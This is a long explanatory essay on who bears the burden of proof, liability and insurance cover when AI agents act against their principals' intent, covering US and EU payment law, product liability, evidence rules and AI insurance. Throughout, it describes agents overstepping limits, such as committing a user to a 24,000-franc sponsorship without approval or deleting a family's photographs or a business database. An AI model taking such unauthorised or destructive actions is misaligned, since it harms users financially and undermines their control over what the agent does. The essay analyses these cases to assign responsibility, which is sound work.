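- The exclusion refers to a "person", and software isn't one. But the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires that a person other than the consumer initiated it. A bank could answer that the software was the consumer's own tool, or that the person who received the card details was the provider.
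- A user who signed a mandate for one shop and $200 could argue that they never furnished general access to the account. This seems a better argument, though no court appears to have tested it.
- The regulation turns on actual authority, so the user could say that they never authorised this particular purchase. FBT Gibbons regards the question as open.

Even then, a transfer counts as unauthorised only if the consumer received no benefit from it, and a ticket is a benefit even if it includes an unpleasant overnight stop.

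The EU's counterpart is the second Payment Services Directive of 2015. If a customer denies authorising a payment, Article 72 requires the payment firm to prove that it authenticated and correctly recorded the payment. The firm's record that somebody used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove the customer's consent. The directive goes further than the US rule because it has no equally explicit exclusion for a person who exceeds their authority. But a customer who agreed in advance to let an agent pay within a limit has probably consented to payments within it, even foolish ones. A customer who handed over a password also risks a finding of gross negligence, which removes the directive's cap on their liability.

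Article 76 deals more directly with disappointed expectations. A payer can recover an authorised payment made through the seller if the authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the payment was more than the payer could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and the circumstances. Here the payment firm can require the payer to prove both points. This could help a user whose agent paid €900 for a room that normally costs €150, but not one whose agent booked the wrong hotel at the expected price.

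### Defective products in the European Union

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but other provisions make this easier.

Under Article 9 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. It must also presume this if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably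 foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules look well suited to cases where only the provider has the agent's log. But they don't help with most departures, because the directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. Heyneman couldn't use it to recover the price of a sponsorship. A company whose agent deleted a business database couldn't claim either, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes and allows only natural persons to claim.

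Product liability law could apply if a user asked an agent to "clear some space" and the agent deleted ten years of family photographs. The user could obtain the agent's log if the claim was plausible. But a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Misreading the request doesn't prove a defect, especially if "clear some space" could reasonably cover old photographs. It would be easier to call the agent defective because it deleted them without asking or keeping a copy.

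The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, with disclosure rules and presumptions for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. A European user with a purely financial loss therefore relies mostly on contract, payment law and national rules of evidence.

### When a record is missing

Courts have long punished parties who hide evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce the stones in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. Lawyers call this an adverse inference, which means the decider assumes the missing evidence would have hurt the party who should have produced it.

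The consequence was milder in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had a screenshot of the airline's chatbot giving wrong advice on bereavement fares. One of Air Canada's defences was that its tariff, the document containing its contract terms, barred his claim. Air Canada described those terms but didn't give the tribunal the relevant part of the tariff. The tribunal held that a party who relies on a contract has to provide it, and that Air Canada hadn't proved this defence.

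Air Canada had the burden of proving its own defence and didn't meet it. This wasn't strictly an adverse inference, because the tribunal didn't assume that the tariff favoured Moffatt. A provider that claims its log shows the user approved an action, but doesn't produce the log, would be in the same position. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but few judges would disagree on this point.

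In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records, such as an agent's logs. It applies when a log that should have been preserved for litigation is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the log cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting that side present evidence about the missing log. The judge can presume that the log was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

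The requirement of intent makes sense in terms of probability. Suppose a provider accidentally loses 1% of its logs regardless of content, and staff deliberately destroy another 2% of the logs that record real departures. A missing log is then three times as likely after a departure, which raises the probability of a departure from 30% to 56%. If a storage failure wiped every customer's log for that hour, a missing log is equally likely either way and the probability stays at 30%. Negligence may deserve a penalty, but it is weak evidence of what the log contained.

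Rule 37(e) leaves some large gaps for disputes about agents. It covers only lost information, so it doesn't apply if the log never recorded an email's recipient. The duty to preserve records begins only when a party should expect litigation, so a provider that routinely deletes logs after 30 days may do nothing wrong if the user complains on day 40. This is a reason for users to complain in writing and ask the provider to keep the log. The rule also applies to users, who could face the same sanctions if they complain and clear their chat history the next day.

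### The cost of keeping records

One proposal is to put the burden of proof on whoever could have kept the missing record at the lowest cost. This borrows from an economic idea associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, that the law should place a loss on the party who could have avoided it at the lowest cost.

That party is usually the provider. FBT Gibbons lists five records that will decide most disputed purchases: the user's instruction, the agent's permissions when it acted, how it reached its decision, the merchant's terms as presented, and the payment authorisation. The provider's software handles at least the first three, though the agent's own account of its reasoning is weak evidence. The bank often sees very little. An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks just like the customer to the bank and leaves no separate audit trail, according to National Law Review's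 *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

The cost of keeping records adds up even when each one is cheap. If a log costs one cent per task and one task in 10,000 leads to a dispute, the provider spends $100 on logs for every dispute. That is worth spending when the dispute is over a $31,000 sponsorship, but not when it is over a €40 difference in fares, unless the provider also uses the logs to improve its product. Keeping private conversations for a long time also puts users' privacy at risk. If an agent runs entirely on the user's computer, the user may be able to keep the records most cheaply.

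Providers can reasonably object to bearing the whole burden of proof, because they can record what a user typed but can't know what the user meant. If a user says after the event, "I never fly with small airlines," the provider has to prove that the user had no such preference. Users would have reason to invent preferences like this whenever a purchase disappointed them. Providers would then pay doubtful claims and raise prices, or make their agents ask users about everything.

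### Splitting the burden

One compromise is to make the provider prove what the agent did and what instructions and information it had. The principal would have to prove any wish that those records don't contain, and show that the agent had some sign of it.

The overnight flight is an easy case under this rule. The provider meets its burden by producing the complete log. The user then loses unless they can prove that they wanted to avoid overnight stops, perhaps from earlier bookings that the agent could see.

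In the Davos case, if Heyneman testifies that he typed a limit of 2,000 francs and the provider can't produce the prompt, the decider should accept his account unless something else contradicts it. If he says only that he never meant to pay, he has to prove that. He could still argue that the agent should have asked, and the provider would have to show whether it did.

If the user deleted the conversation, the burden of proving what the instruction said should return to the user. Otherwise, users could destroy the evidence and benefit from its absence. The same applies to agents that keep their logs only on the user's machine. It makes more sense to assign the burden to whoever controls the record than to always assign it to the provider.

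The split also doesn't cover whether the agent's reading was reasonable, since that question is about neither actions nor wishes. When both sides agree on the words and the context, the decider has to judge this, and the answer rarely depends on who has the burden of proof. If the decider can't choose, there is a fair argument that the provider should lose, since it is relying on reasonableness to excuse a result its customer didn't want.

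A log written by the provider's own software satisfies the provider's burden of production, but it shouldn't automatically satisfy the burden of persuasion. If the user gives a specific reason to doubt the log, such as an email it omits, the provider should have to support it with a record from someone else.

EU payment law already divides the burden of proof roughly this way. The payment firm has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment, and a payer who says the amount exceeded their expectations may have to prove it. This won't stop every false claim, but each side has to provide evidence that it could realistically have.

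### Terms that make the customer responsible

Companies can try to avoid these questions of proof by contract. *Anthropic API Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, quotes a warning that actions may not "be error free or operate as you intended." The site also quotes an Instacart term under which tools may "act inconsistently with your intent" and Instacart is not responsible. According to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026), terms effective from 30 October 2026 make Meta's business customers entirely responsible for AI errors. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes the phrase "solely responsible" from what appear to be the same terms.

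Under JPMorgan Chase's new agreement, effective 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an AI agent access authorises everything it does, National Law Review reports. Citigroup made similar changes, though they don't cover the bank's own AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) states that from 24 November the bank may treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer.

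Under a term like this, the customer has authorised whatever the agent does, so it no longer matters what the customer asked for or whether the agent understood it. The previous version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already held customers responsible for transactions by the people they appointed to use their accounts, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it.

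Benton notes that a US bank can't use an agreement to increase a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers, and that consumers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If a thief steals the agent's credentials and empties the account, a term that calls the theft authorised should therefore be unenforceable. The ban may not help if the agent merely misreads its instruction, because the regulation probably treats that payment as authorised anyway, in which case the term takes away no protection the customer had.

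In the EU, courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers. The 1993 directive on unfair terms says that a term may be unfair if, for example, it shifts to the consumer a burden of proof that the law places on the other party. The Product Liability Directive also bars companies from using contracts to exclude their liability under it. American courts can strike out unconscionably one-sided terms, but they often enforce plain disclaimers, particularly between businesses.

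Business customers in Britain have somewhat more protection than the terms suggest. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* explains that the implied duty of reasonable care and skill covers contracts for AI agents, although suppliers often replace it with a promise of good industry practice. Where the supplier uses its own standard terms, an exclusion generally has to be reasonable. Both the implied duty and the promise concern how carefully the supplier developed the agent, not whether it does what the customer wanted, so the customer may need evidence about testing and known faults in addition to the log.

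*Bankerna*, from the Swedish business news site Realtid, reports that Wells Fargo's new terms require customers to withdraw an agent's authority in time, keep evidence that they did so, and show it to the bank on request. A spokesperson said that customers can give and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. That is a reasonable argument for asking customers to keep the evidence, but the federal rule depends on whether the customer has notified the bank, and it leaves the bank to prove authorisation. A customer who has sent that notice shouldn't lose because they can't also produce a screenshot from the agent's settings page. A customer who has only switched the agent off should also tell the bank, in case the agent keeps going.

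## How insurers can decide claims that turn on intent

If a customer's bank and provider have both disclaimed responsibility for an agent's mistakes, the customer may look to an insurer. Insurance can avoid the question of fault because the insurer agrees in advance to pay if a described event occurs, but someone still has to decide whether it occurred. If the event is that an agent did something its principal didn't intend, a claims handler faces the same difficulty as a judge, usually with less time and money.

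### The stages of a claim

Suppose Heyneman had held an imaginary policy covering "loss from any act of an AI agent that the insured did not intend". His claim would go through five stages:

1. Notice. He tells the insurer what happened. Policies usually require this promptly, and a delay could also cost him the evidence if the provider deletes its logs.
2. Coverage trigger. He normally has to prove that the event described in the policy took place. Here, that means proving that he didn't intend the sponsorship.
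3. Exclusions. The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, such as one for debts the insured took on by contract.
4. Proof of loss. He documents the amount. He apparently never paid for the sponsorship, so his loss may be only what he paid to attend, less whatever he would have spent on Davos anyway.
5. Recovery from the provider. After paying him, the insurer can take over his claim against Tasklet's maker, a right called subrogation.

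The insurer gets no better claim against the provider than Heyneman had, so if he accepted terms that validly excluded the provider's liability, the insurer recovers nothing. The tests may also differ, so the insurer could pay Heyneman because he didn't intend the deal, then lose its claim against the provider because the agent's reading was reasonable. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes another likely dispute, in which the customer blames the developer and the developer says the customer misconfigured the agent.

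Courts generally read unclear contract wording against the party that drafted it, which here is the insurer. The rule is weaker when a large company negotiated the wording of its policy. "Did not intend" is unclear because Heyneman intended the agent to negotiate overnight but presumably didn't intend this deal. A court would probably choose the meaning that gets him paid. Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* warns of a similar problem with older policies that don't mention AI, which a court might interpret in the policyholder's favour, leaving the insurer with a risk it never priced.

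### Why intent makes a poor trigger

The insured knows what they wanted, or at least whether they had a view. The insurer can't observe this, and a bad result gives the insured a reason to misstate it. A user who was willing to risk a missed connection for a cheap ticket can say after missing the connection that they never wanted to take that risk. Even an honest user may misremember what they wanted.

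The insured can also keep quiet about unauthorised purchases that turn out well. They have less reason to write careful instructions once they are covered, because a vague request makes it easier to deny having wanted the result.

Intent causes less trouble as an exclusion. DAN RRG (2026), an insurer for the diving industry, has a standard one in its general liability policy for injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the Insured." If a dive shop's customer gets hurt, anyone can see the injury, and the shop doesn't have to prove what it intended. Few businesses expect or intend harm, and the insurer has to prove that this one did. Under Heyneman's imaginary policy, by contrast, every claim would depend on the insured's state of mind.

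### Costly verification

The economist Robert Townsend studied a general version of this problem in 1979. In his model, one party privately learns how much money they have, and the other can find out only by paying for a check. The two agree beforehand which reports to check. All unchecked reports must lead to the same payment, because otherwise the first party would always choose the one that pays best.

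If an insurer paid $10,000 without investigation to anyone who said "I didn't intend it", every claimant would have a reason to say so. In Townsend's framework, the insurer should investigate before paying one claimant more than another, and leave small losses with the insured where a check would cost too much. This is one justification for a deductible, the first part of a loss that the insured bears. Townsend also showed that checking claims at random can work better than following a fixed rule. If a false claim brings in $10,000, a claimant caught lying pays a $10,000 penalty instead, and checks always detect lies, then checking slightly more than half of claims at random is enough to make lying unprofitable.

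But the model assumes that a check reveals the truth. That is nearly right for a bank balance, and perhaps for a written spending limit. An investigator trying to establish an unwritten wish could spend thousands of dollars and still have only a plausible account of it.

Economists who study contracts therefore distinguish what the parties can observe from what a court can verify. Heyneman and a business partner might both know that he would never spend 24,000 francs on publicity, but without written evidence, they may be unable to prove it to an outsider. The insurer is worse off than the partner because it can neither observe nor verify his intent.

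### What an unreliable check does to the price

Consider a policy meant to pay only for true departures, meaning acts that the user didn't want and gave the agent no good reason to think they wanted. In a year, 1% of policies suffer one. Another 4% suffer a bad result from a reasonable reading, which the policy isn't meant to cover. Each loss is $10,000, and everyone who has one claims. The insurer accepts 90% of the claims for true departures and 25% of the others. Its expected payout per policy is

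0.01 × 0.90 × $10,000 = $90 for true departures

0.04 × 0.25 × $10,000 = $100 for reasonable readings

or $190 in total. With perfect verification it would pay every true departure and nothing else, which would cost $100. So over half of the $190 goes to claims the policy wasn't meant to cover, even though the insurer rejects three-quarters of them. Buyers pay nearly twice as much, and one in ten of those with a true departure still gets nothing.

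With these invented figures, perfect verification would save $90 a policy. There are five claims for every 100 policies, so the insurer could spend up to $1,800 investigating each claim, or 18% of the $10,000 loss. That would pay for a few hours of expert work, but 18% of a €40 difference in fares is only €7.20.

If claimants learned which answers succeed, and the insurer accepted half of the claims in which the agent had read its instructions reasonably, the expected payout would rise to $290 a policy. Careful users, who rarely claim, would have reason to cancel, and the average cost of covering those who remained would rise again. If the insurer instead required documents for every claim, and accepted 60% of the true departures and 5% of the others, it would pay out only $80 a policy, but four in ten people with a true departure would get nothing.

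### A precedent in employee dishonesty cover

Insurers have made cover depend on intent before. From around 1980, standard US policies covering employers against theft and fraud by their staff required the employee to have acted with "manifest intent" to cause the employer a loss and to obtain a financial benefit. "Manifest" suggests an intent that others can see, but American courts disagreed for years about what it required.

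Some courts looked for the employee's actual purpose. In *Glusband v. Fittin Cunningham & Lauzon* (1989), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over a fund manager's improper trades because he had hoped they would make money for the fund. Other courts were willing to infer intent from the consequences of the employee's conduct. In *First National Bank of Louisville v. Lustig* (1992), a case about a loan officer's bad loans, another appeals court held that manifest intent exists when a result is substantially certain to follow. An employer could therefore win in one court and lose in another on similar facts.

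Around 2000, standard forms for ordinary businesses largely replaced the phrase with "theft", defined as an unlawful taking of property. Insurers still have to consider the employee's state of mind to some extent, but missing money and false invoices usually provide much of the evidence.

The problem would be worse with AI agents. The employer often had to prove the intent of an employee who denied it. A claim about an agent depends on what the claimant intended, and the claimant may be the only witness to that.

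Two other features of dishonesty cover would be worth copying. Many policies exclude losses that the employer can prove only by showing that stock or profits are lower than expected, because a shortage doesn't prove theft. Similarly, an agent's bad purchase shouldn't by itself prove that it departed from its principal's intent. Cover for an employee typically ends once the employer learns that the employee has acted dishonestly. Cover for an agent could stop once the insured knows that the agent ignores spending limits, and resume once someone fixes the fault.

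### Triggers that an insurer can check

An insurer can avoid asking about intent by basing coverage on a verifiable event that usually accompanies a departure, though no such event accompanies every departure.

| Trigger | What the insurer checks | What stays uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a written limit | The instruction and the purchase | Wishes the user never wrote down, such as avoiding an overnight stop |
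| Action outside a signed mandate | The mandate and the receipt | Errors the agent drafted into the mandate, and deals made by text message |
| Loss above a threshold | The amount | Small losses, however obvious the mistake |
| Accuracy below an agreed rate | Test results or order records | One ruinous mistake by an agent that is usually right |
| Large commitment without recorded approval | The amount and the approval record | Small purchases, and large ones the user approved by mistake |

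Suppose 40% of the true departures in the earlier example break a written limit. Paying only for those would cost $40 a policy. Few of the bad results from reasonable readings would qualify, but the other 60% of true departures would also go unpaid. This trigger also encourages users to write limits down, though the policy should accept only limits that an outsider can check. An instruction such as "don't buy anything I wouldn't like" would again require the insurer to decide what the user intended.

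A signed mandate is even easier to check, but insurance against purchases outside it may be of little use, because working payment software already refuses them. The insurer would mostly be covering failures of that software.

Paying every claim above a loss threshold requires the least investigation but costs the insurer the most. With a $5,000 threshold, the five in every 100 policyholders who had a bad result would all qualify, so the insurer would pay an average of $500 per policy, or $250 if it deducted the first $5,000 from each claim. It would cover losses from reasonable readings of the instructions and ordinary bad luck as well as from departures. Policyholders would have no need to lie about what they wanted, but they would also have little reason to instruct the agent carefully.

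For large losses, the approval trigger looks the most promising. The Davos deal would qualify, unless someone found a record of Heyneman approving it. The overnight stop wouldn't, which seems tolerable since the fare difference was €40. A user could still claim for an unapproved deal that they privately welcomed and later regretted. Insurers could limit this by requiring users to object within a day or two of learning about the deal.

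### Policies on sale

Armilla, a company that arranges AI insurance backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, has sold cover with several kinds of trigger. One80's *AI Software Performance Warranty* (2024) is a sample term sheet for its warranty, which covers a buyer if AI software misses the performance and fairness metrics set in an assessment. The buyer must first notify the vendor and give it time to fix the problem. The buyer can recover at most the annual cost of the model, so a company that pays $20,000 a year could recover at most $20,000 of a $31,000 loss.

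Armilla's liability policy followed in 2025. Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance* describes the policy's trigger as underperformance, including failure of the AI "to perform as intended". The phrase doesn't specify whose intention counts. It could mean the developer's specification for the product or the result the user had in mind.

More recent descriptions are more concrete. Armilla (2026) lists "measurable underperformance" as one kind of model error, and defines agent failures as claims arising from incorrect decisions, improper tool use or escalation errors. Armilla's current product page, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with an order-accuracy metric written into the policy. The agent falls below that metric and orders from the wrong suppliers, and clients claim their extra costs. The policy covers those claims without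 anyone having to determine what was intended.

A metric must be measured over enough orders to be reliable. Suppose the agreed rate is 98% and the agent gets 99% of orders right in the long run. Over 100 orders, it still has about an 8% chance of making at least three mistakes, which would put it below the agreed rate. The rate also doesn't measure the size of a mistake, so an agent that makes 150 mistakes in 10,000 orders stays above 98% even if one of them costs a million dollars. Whether such a loss would count under Armilla's broader heading of "incorrect decisions" depends on the wording of the individual policy.

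The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with a technical standard and audits designed to make agents fail. According to Fortune (2025), the price depends on how safe the system is, and the cover could apply if, for example, an assistant misquotes tax information. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, aims its AI cover at smaller businesses. It lists claims for injury, property damage, advertising injury and copyright infringement, and gives the example of a cleaning robot that hits a customer. Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses* reports that other insurers will add this cover to their own policies once regulators approve it.

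The Armilla and HSB liability policies mainly cover claims by third parties, not complaints from the person who instructed the agent. If an agent books its user an unpleasant flight, the user faces no third-party claim. The Swiss businessman's demand for 24,000 francs is a claim against someone, but liability policies often exclude debts under a contract.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. Public materials supported a position in 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these, 52.7% indicated cover, 19.7% indicated an exclusion, and the rest were unclear. AIUC's product alone seemed to cover 44 threats. But Leung and colleagues didn't see the contracts, and counted a threat as covered if a public description named it or used broad enough language. They therefore treat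 their count as an upper limit on the cover insurers visibly offer. It can't predict whether an insurer would pay a particular claim.

### Exclusions that ignore intent

The new AI exclusions do not depend on what the principal intended. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for US insurers, published three optional exclusions for general liability policies, effective from January 2026. One of them, *Exclusion* (2025), applies to products a business has sold and work it has finished. It removes cover for injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a trained system that can create content or responses. An insurer relying on it has to prove only that the injury or damage arose out of such a system.

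Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a wider form that also applies to advertising injury, which includes defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Berkley intends it for policies covering directors, professional errors and fiduciaries, where claims for purely financial loss are common. If a consultant's agent misreads a client's request and the client sues, the exclusion would probably apply whether or not the agent's reading was reasonable.

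So a business may struggle to prove that it qualifies for cover under one policy, while its insurer can easily prove that an exclusion applies under another. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a description of the ISO forms as the "spark" of a boom in AI exclusions. The forms remain optional, so a buyer has to check whether the insurer has added one.

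The law firm Fenwick considers cyber insurance still the steadiest source of cover for AI risks, but it is poorly suited to losses from an agent's departure from intent. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that cyber wording assumes an intruder. If a company's own agent deletes records using valid credentials, the policy may not be triggered. Limits can also be low, so a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim.

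The insurer Chubb advises buyers of crime policies to check whether an AI-generated output counts as an "instruction" under the policy wording. If it does, a payment order written by an agent might qualify as the company's own instruction, regardless of what its staff wanted.

### Pricing agents from their logs

Two 2026 papers propose better ways to insure agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calculates a price from the trace, the sequence of tool calls and messages in an agent's log. A program sorts each action into a class, such as reading, messaging, deleting or moving money. It then scores how irreversible the action is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the task and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data adds nothing to the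 risk.

The program combines these scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms. The expected claim is roughly

chance of a loss × share attributable to the agent × share the insurer bears × loss above the deductible, up to the limit

If a $10,000 loss has a 2% chance of occurring and is 80% attributable to the agent, and the insurer pays 90% of what remains after a $1,000 deductible, the insurer's expected payout is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $9,000 ≈ $130.

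Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. Charging a single price for each product missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, and setting the price by customer, task and trace cut the error to $569. Much of the improvement was inevitable, because the rules that generated the losses also used the trace. The simulation is more informative about which customers subsidise others. Under a single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, which would drive them out of the market.

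Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 real runs of coding agents. Sending the riskiest-looking 18.8% for review cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI models achieved the same reduction but sent 51.3% for review. The dollar losses came from scenarios based on public incidents, not from insurance claims. An expert audit left 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, which is evidence for the labeling rules but not for the dollar amounts. The trace score was a modest predictor. Given one failed run and one successful run, it would rank the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

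Accurate prices didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent either. It had to charge extra for extreme losses. Even with the largest extra charge reported, premiums covered claims and costs only 79.8% of the time, and fewer customers bought cover at those prices.

The method doesn't measure intent. An agent could delete a folder for each of two users and leave identical traces, even though only one of them wanted it deleted. If their assets and policies were also the same, the method would give both the same expected loss. An insurer can use that figure to set a premium or decide when a person should review an action, but not to decide whose claim is genuine. Xu and colleagues also limit the method to agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and a history of similar tasks, so it wouldn't cover an assistant that books flights one day and negotiates sponsorships the next.

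### Preparing for claims before the loss

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cover insuring agents from collecting incident data to paying claims. Three of them, including the lead author, work for AIUC, which has a commercial interest in their recommendations. The report is mostly a plan, and its strongest data on losses come from cyber insurance, where the best-performing quarter of insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole. Trout and colleagues credit this partly to careful selection of customers and required security controls, and they expect the same of AI insurance. That is plausible, but agents have no comparable claims history yet.

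One proposal is for insurers to require logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls, along with test results and incident plans, before a policy begins. A claims handler could then compare what the customer did with what the customer had said they would do. Without these records, the handler has little more than the customer's own account.

The application form could also provide evidence of intent. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, and how much human oversight it has. A business that wrote "our agent never commits us to more than $1,000 without approval" would have stated its wishes before it had any loss to recover. The answer wouldn't cover every request, and a business might exaggerate its caution to get a lower premium. But an insurer could write the $1,000 limit into the policy as the trigger for coverage, which would give the business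 a reason to make its agent's settings match.

Trout and colleagues also recommend excluding losses that originate in the underlying AI model, because a defect in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. They acknowledge that insurers couldn't enforce the exclusion without good records. To find out whether the model or the customer's software was at fault, an investigator might have to run the same prompts on the model alone.

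If an insurer applied this exclusion to a misread instruction, the customer could lose much of the cover they thought they had. Suppose the investigator gives Heyneman's request to the bare model and it usually accepts the sponsorship. The insurer could blame the model and refuse to pay, while Tasklet's maker could cite the same runs as evidence that accepting was a natural reading of the request.

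## Courts, arbitrators and card networks as deciders

If an insurer refuses to pay, the principal can still take the dispute to a court, an arbitrator or a card network. These bodies could reach different results on the same facts, because they ask different questions and have different powers to obtain evidence. Under proposals for automated clearing, software would judge a purchase before the payment becomes final.

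| Decider | What it can compel | How it hears evidence | Cost and speed | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil court | Records and testimony from both sides and from outsiders | Documents, live witnesses, experts | Often years, with heavy legal fees | Judges usually publish them; juries give none |
| Small claims court or tribunal | Much less | Written submissions or a short hearing | Low fees, usually months | Varies |
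| Arbitrator | Records from the parties; outsiders are harder to reach | Documents or a private hearing | Months to more than a year | Usually private |
| Card issuer and network | Very little, but a side that sends no evidence usually loses | Forms and uploaded documents | Usually free for the cardholder; weeks to months | A short explanation to the parties |
| Automated clearing (proposed) | Only the records the parties agreed to supply | Software checks, with a person for hard cases | Seconds to days | A signed record for the parties |

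The principal often can't choose whether a court, an arbitrator or a card network decides the dispute. A provider's standard terms may require arbitration, and card networks handle only disputes about card payments, so they would never rule on the promise that Heyneman's agent made by text message. US federal courts generally hear contract claims between people from different states or countries only if more than $75,000 is at stake. A dispute over his $31,000 deal would normally go to a state court, though many states have evidence rules similar to the federal ones.

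### Obtaining prompts and logs

The main advantage of a US court is discovery, the stage at which each side can demand relevant records from the other. A user could ask for the full conversation, the system prompt, the permission settings and every tool call in the disputed task. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld a much larger disclosure order, which required OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news publishers suing it over copyright.

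The burden of a request has to be proportionate to the case. A provider can easily produce one user's log, but a judge is unlikely to make it search a million other users' logs for similar mistakes when the dispute is over a €40 fare difference. If the provider objects that its system prompt is a trade secret, the judge can limit who reads it. A party can also subpoena the merchant or the mail company, which may have a record independent of the provider's log. Courts in many other countries allow much less discovery.

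Privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. Neither covers an ordinary request to book a flight. Users are more likely to run into trouble after a loss, when they ask a chatbot whether they have a case. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence were not protected. He had written them without his lawyers' direction, and the judge didn't accept that they were confidential. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a plaintiff who had no lawyer to hand over similar material. The law is unsettled, so a user who admits to a chatbot that they told the agent to book at any price may have that admission used against them in court.

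Providers face the same question about their internal investigations. An engineer's report written for the company's lawyers may be protected from disclosure, but the log the engineer analysed isn't.

### Getting machine records admitted

A party who wants to use a log as evidence must authenticate it, which under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence means offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the party claims. One way, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the system that made the log and show that it produces accurate results. The Texas Law Review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the possible repeal of that provision. Rule 902 lets a qualified person certify an electronic record in writing, so a provider's engineer may not have to testify.

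This standard is low enough that a log could meet it and still leave out the event that matters. The other side would then have to persuade the judge or jury not to rely on the log.

The rule against hearsay should not usually exclude records of an agent's tool calls or the user's prompts. Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement, offered to prove that what it asserts is true. An automatically recorded tool call isn't a person's statement. A user's prompt is, but a party normally offers it to show what instruction the agent received, and an instruction is neither true nor false.

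### Proposed Rule 707

A language model's opinion that the agent read its instructions sensibly raises a harder evidentiary problem than a log does. If a human expert gave that opinion, Rule 702 would require it to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party might avoid that requirement by offering the model's output without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system. Judge Furman chairs the committee, which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts.

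The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's tests to such output, and published a draft in August 2025. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad.

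On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the text but did not recommend adopting it. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof of reliability only in exceptional circumstances and with reasonable notice to the other side.

In June the Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting, sent the proposal back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which represents mainly corporate and defence interests, mentions a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on this draft and a separate one, Rule 901(c), in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect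 for over three years.

For now, Rule 707 doesn't bind anyone. If a court adopted the May version, it would probably apply to a model's interpretation of "cheapest" as allowing an overnight stop, but not to a record that an agent sent an email at 3:05, which a witness could report without being an expert. It could also apply to the agent's written reasons if a party offered them as an expert explanation rather than as part of what happened. Requiring an expert seems right for a five-figure claim, but the expert would cost more than a small purchase such as a ticket.

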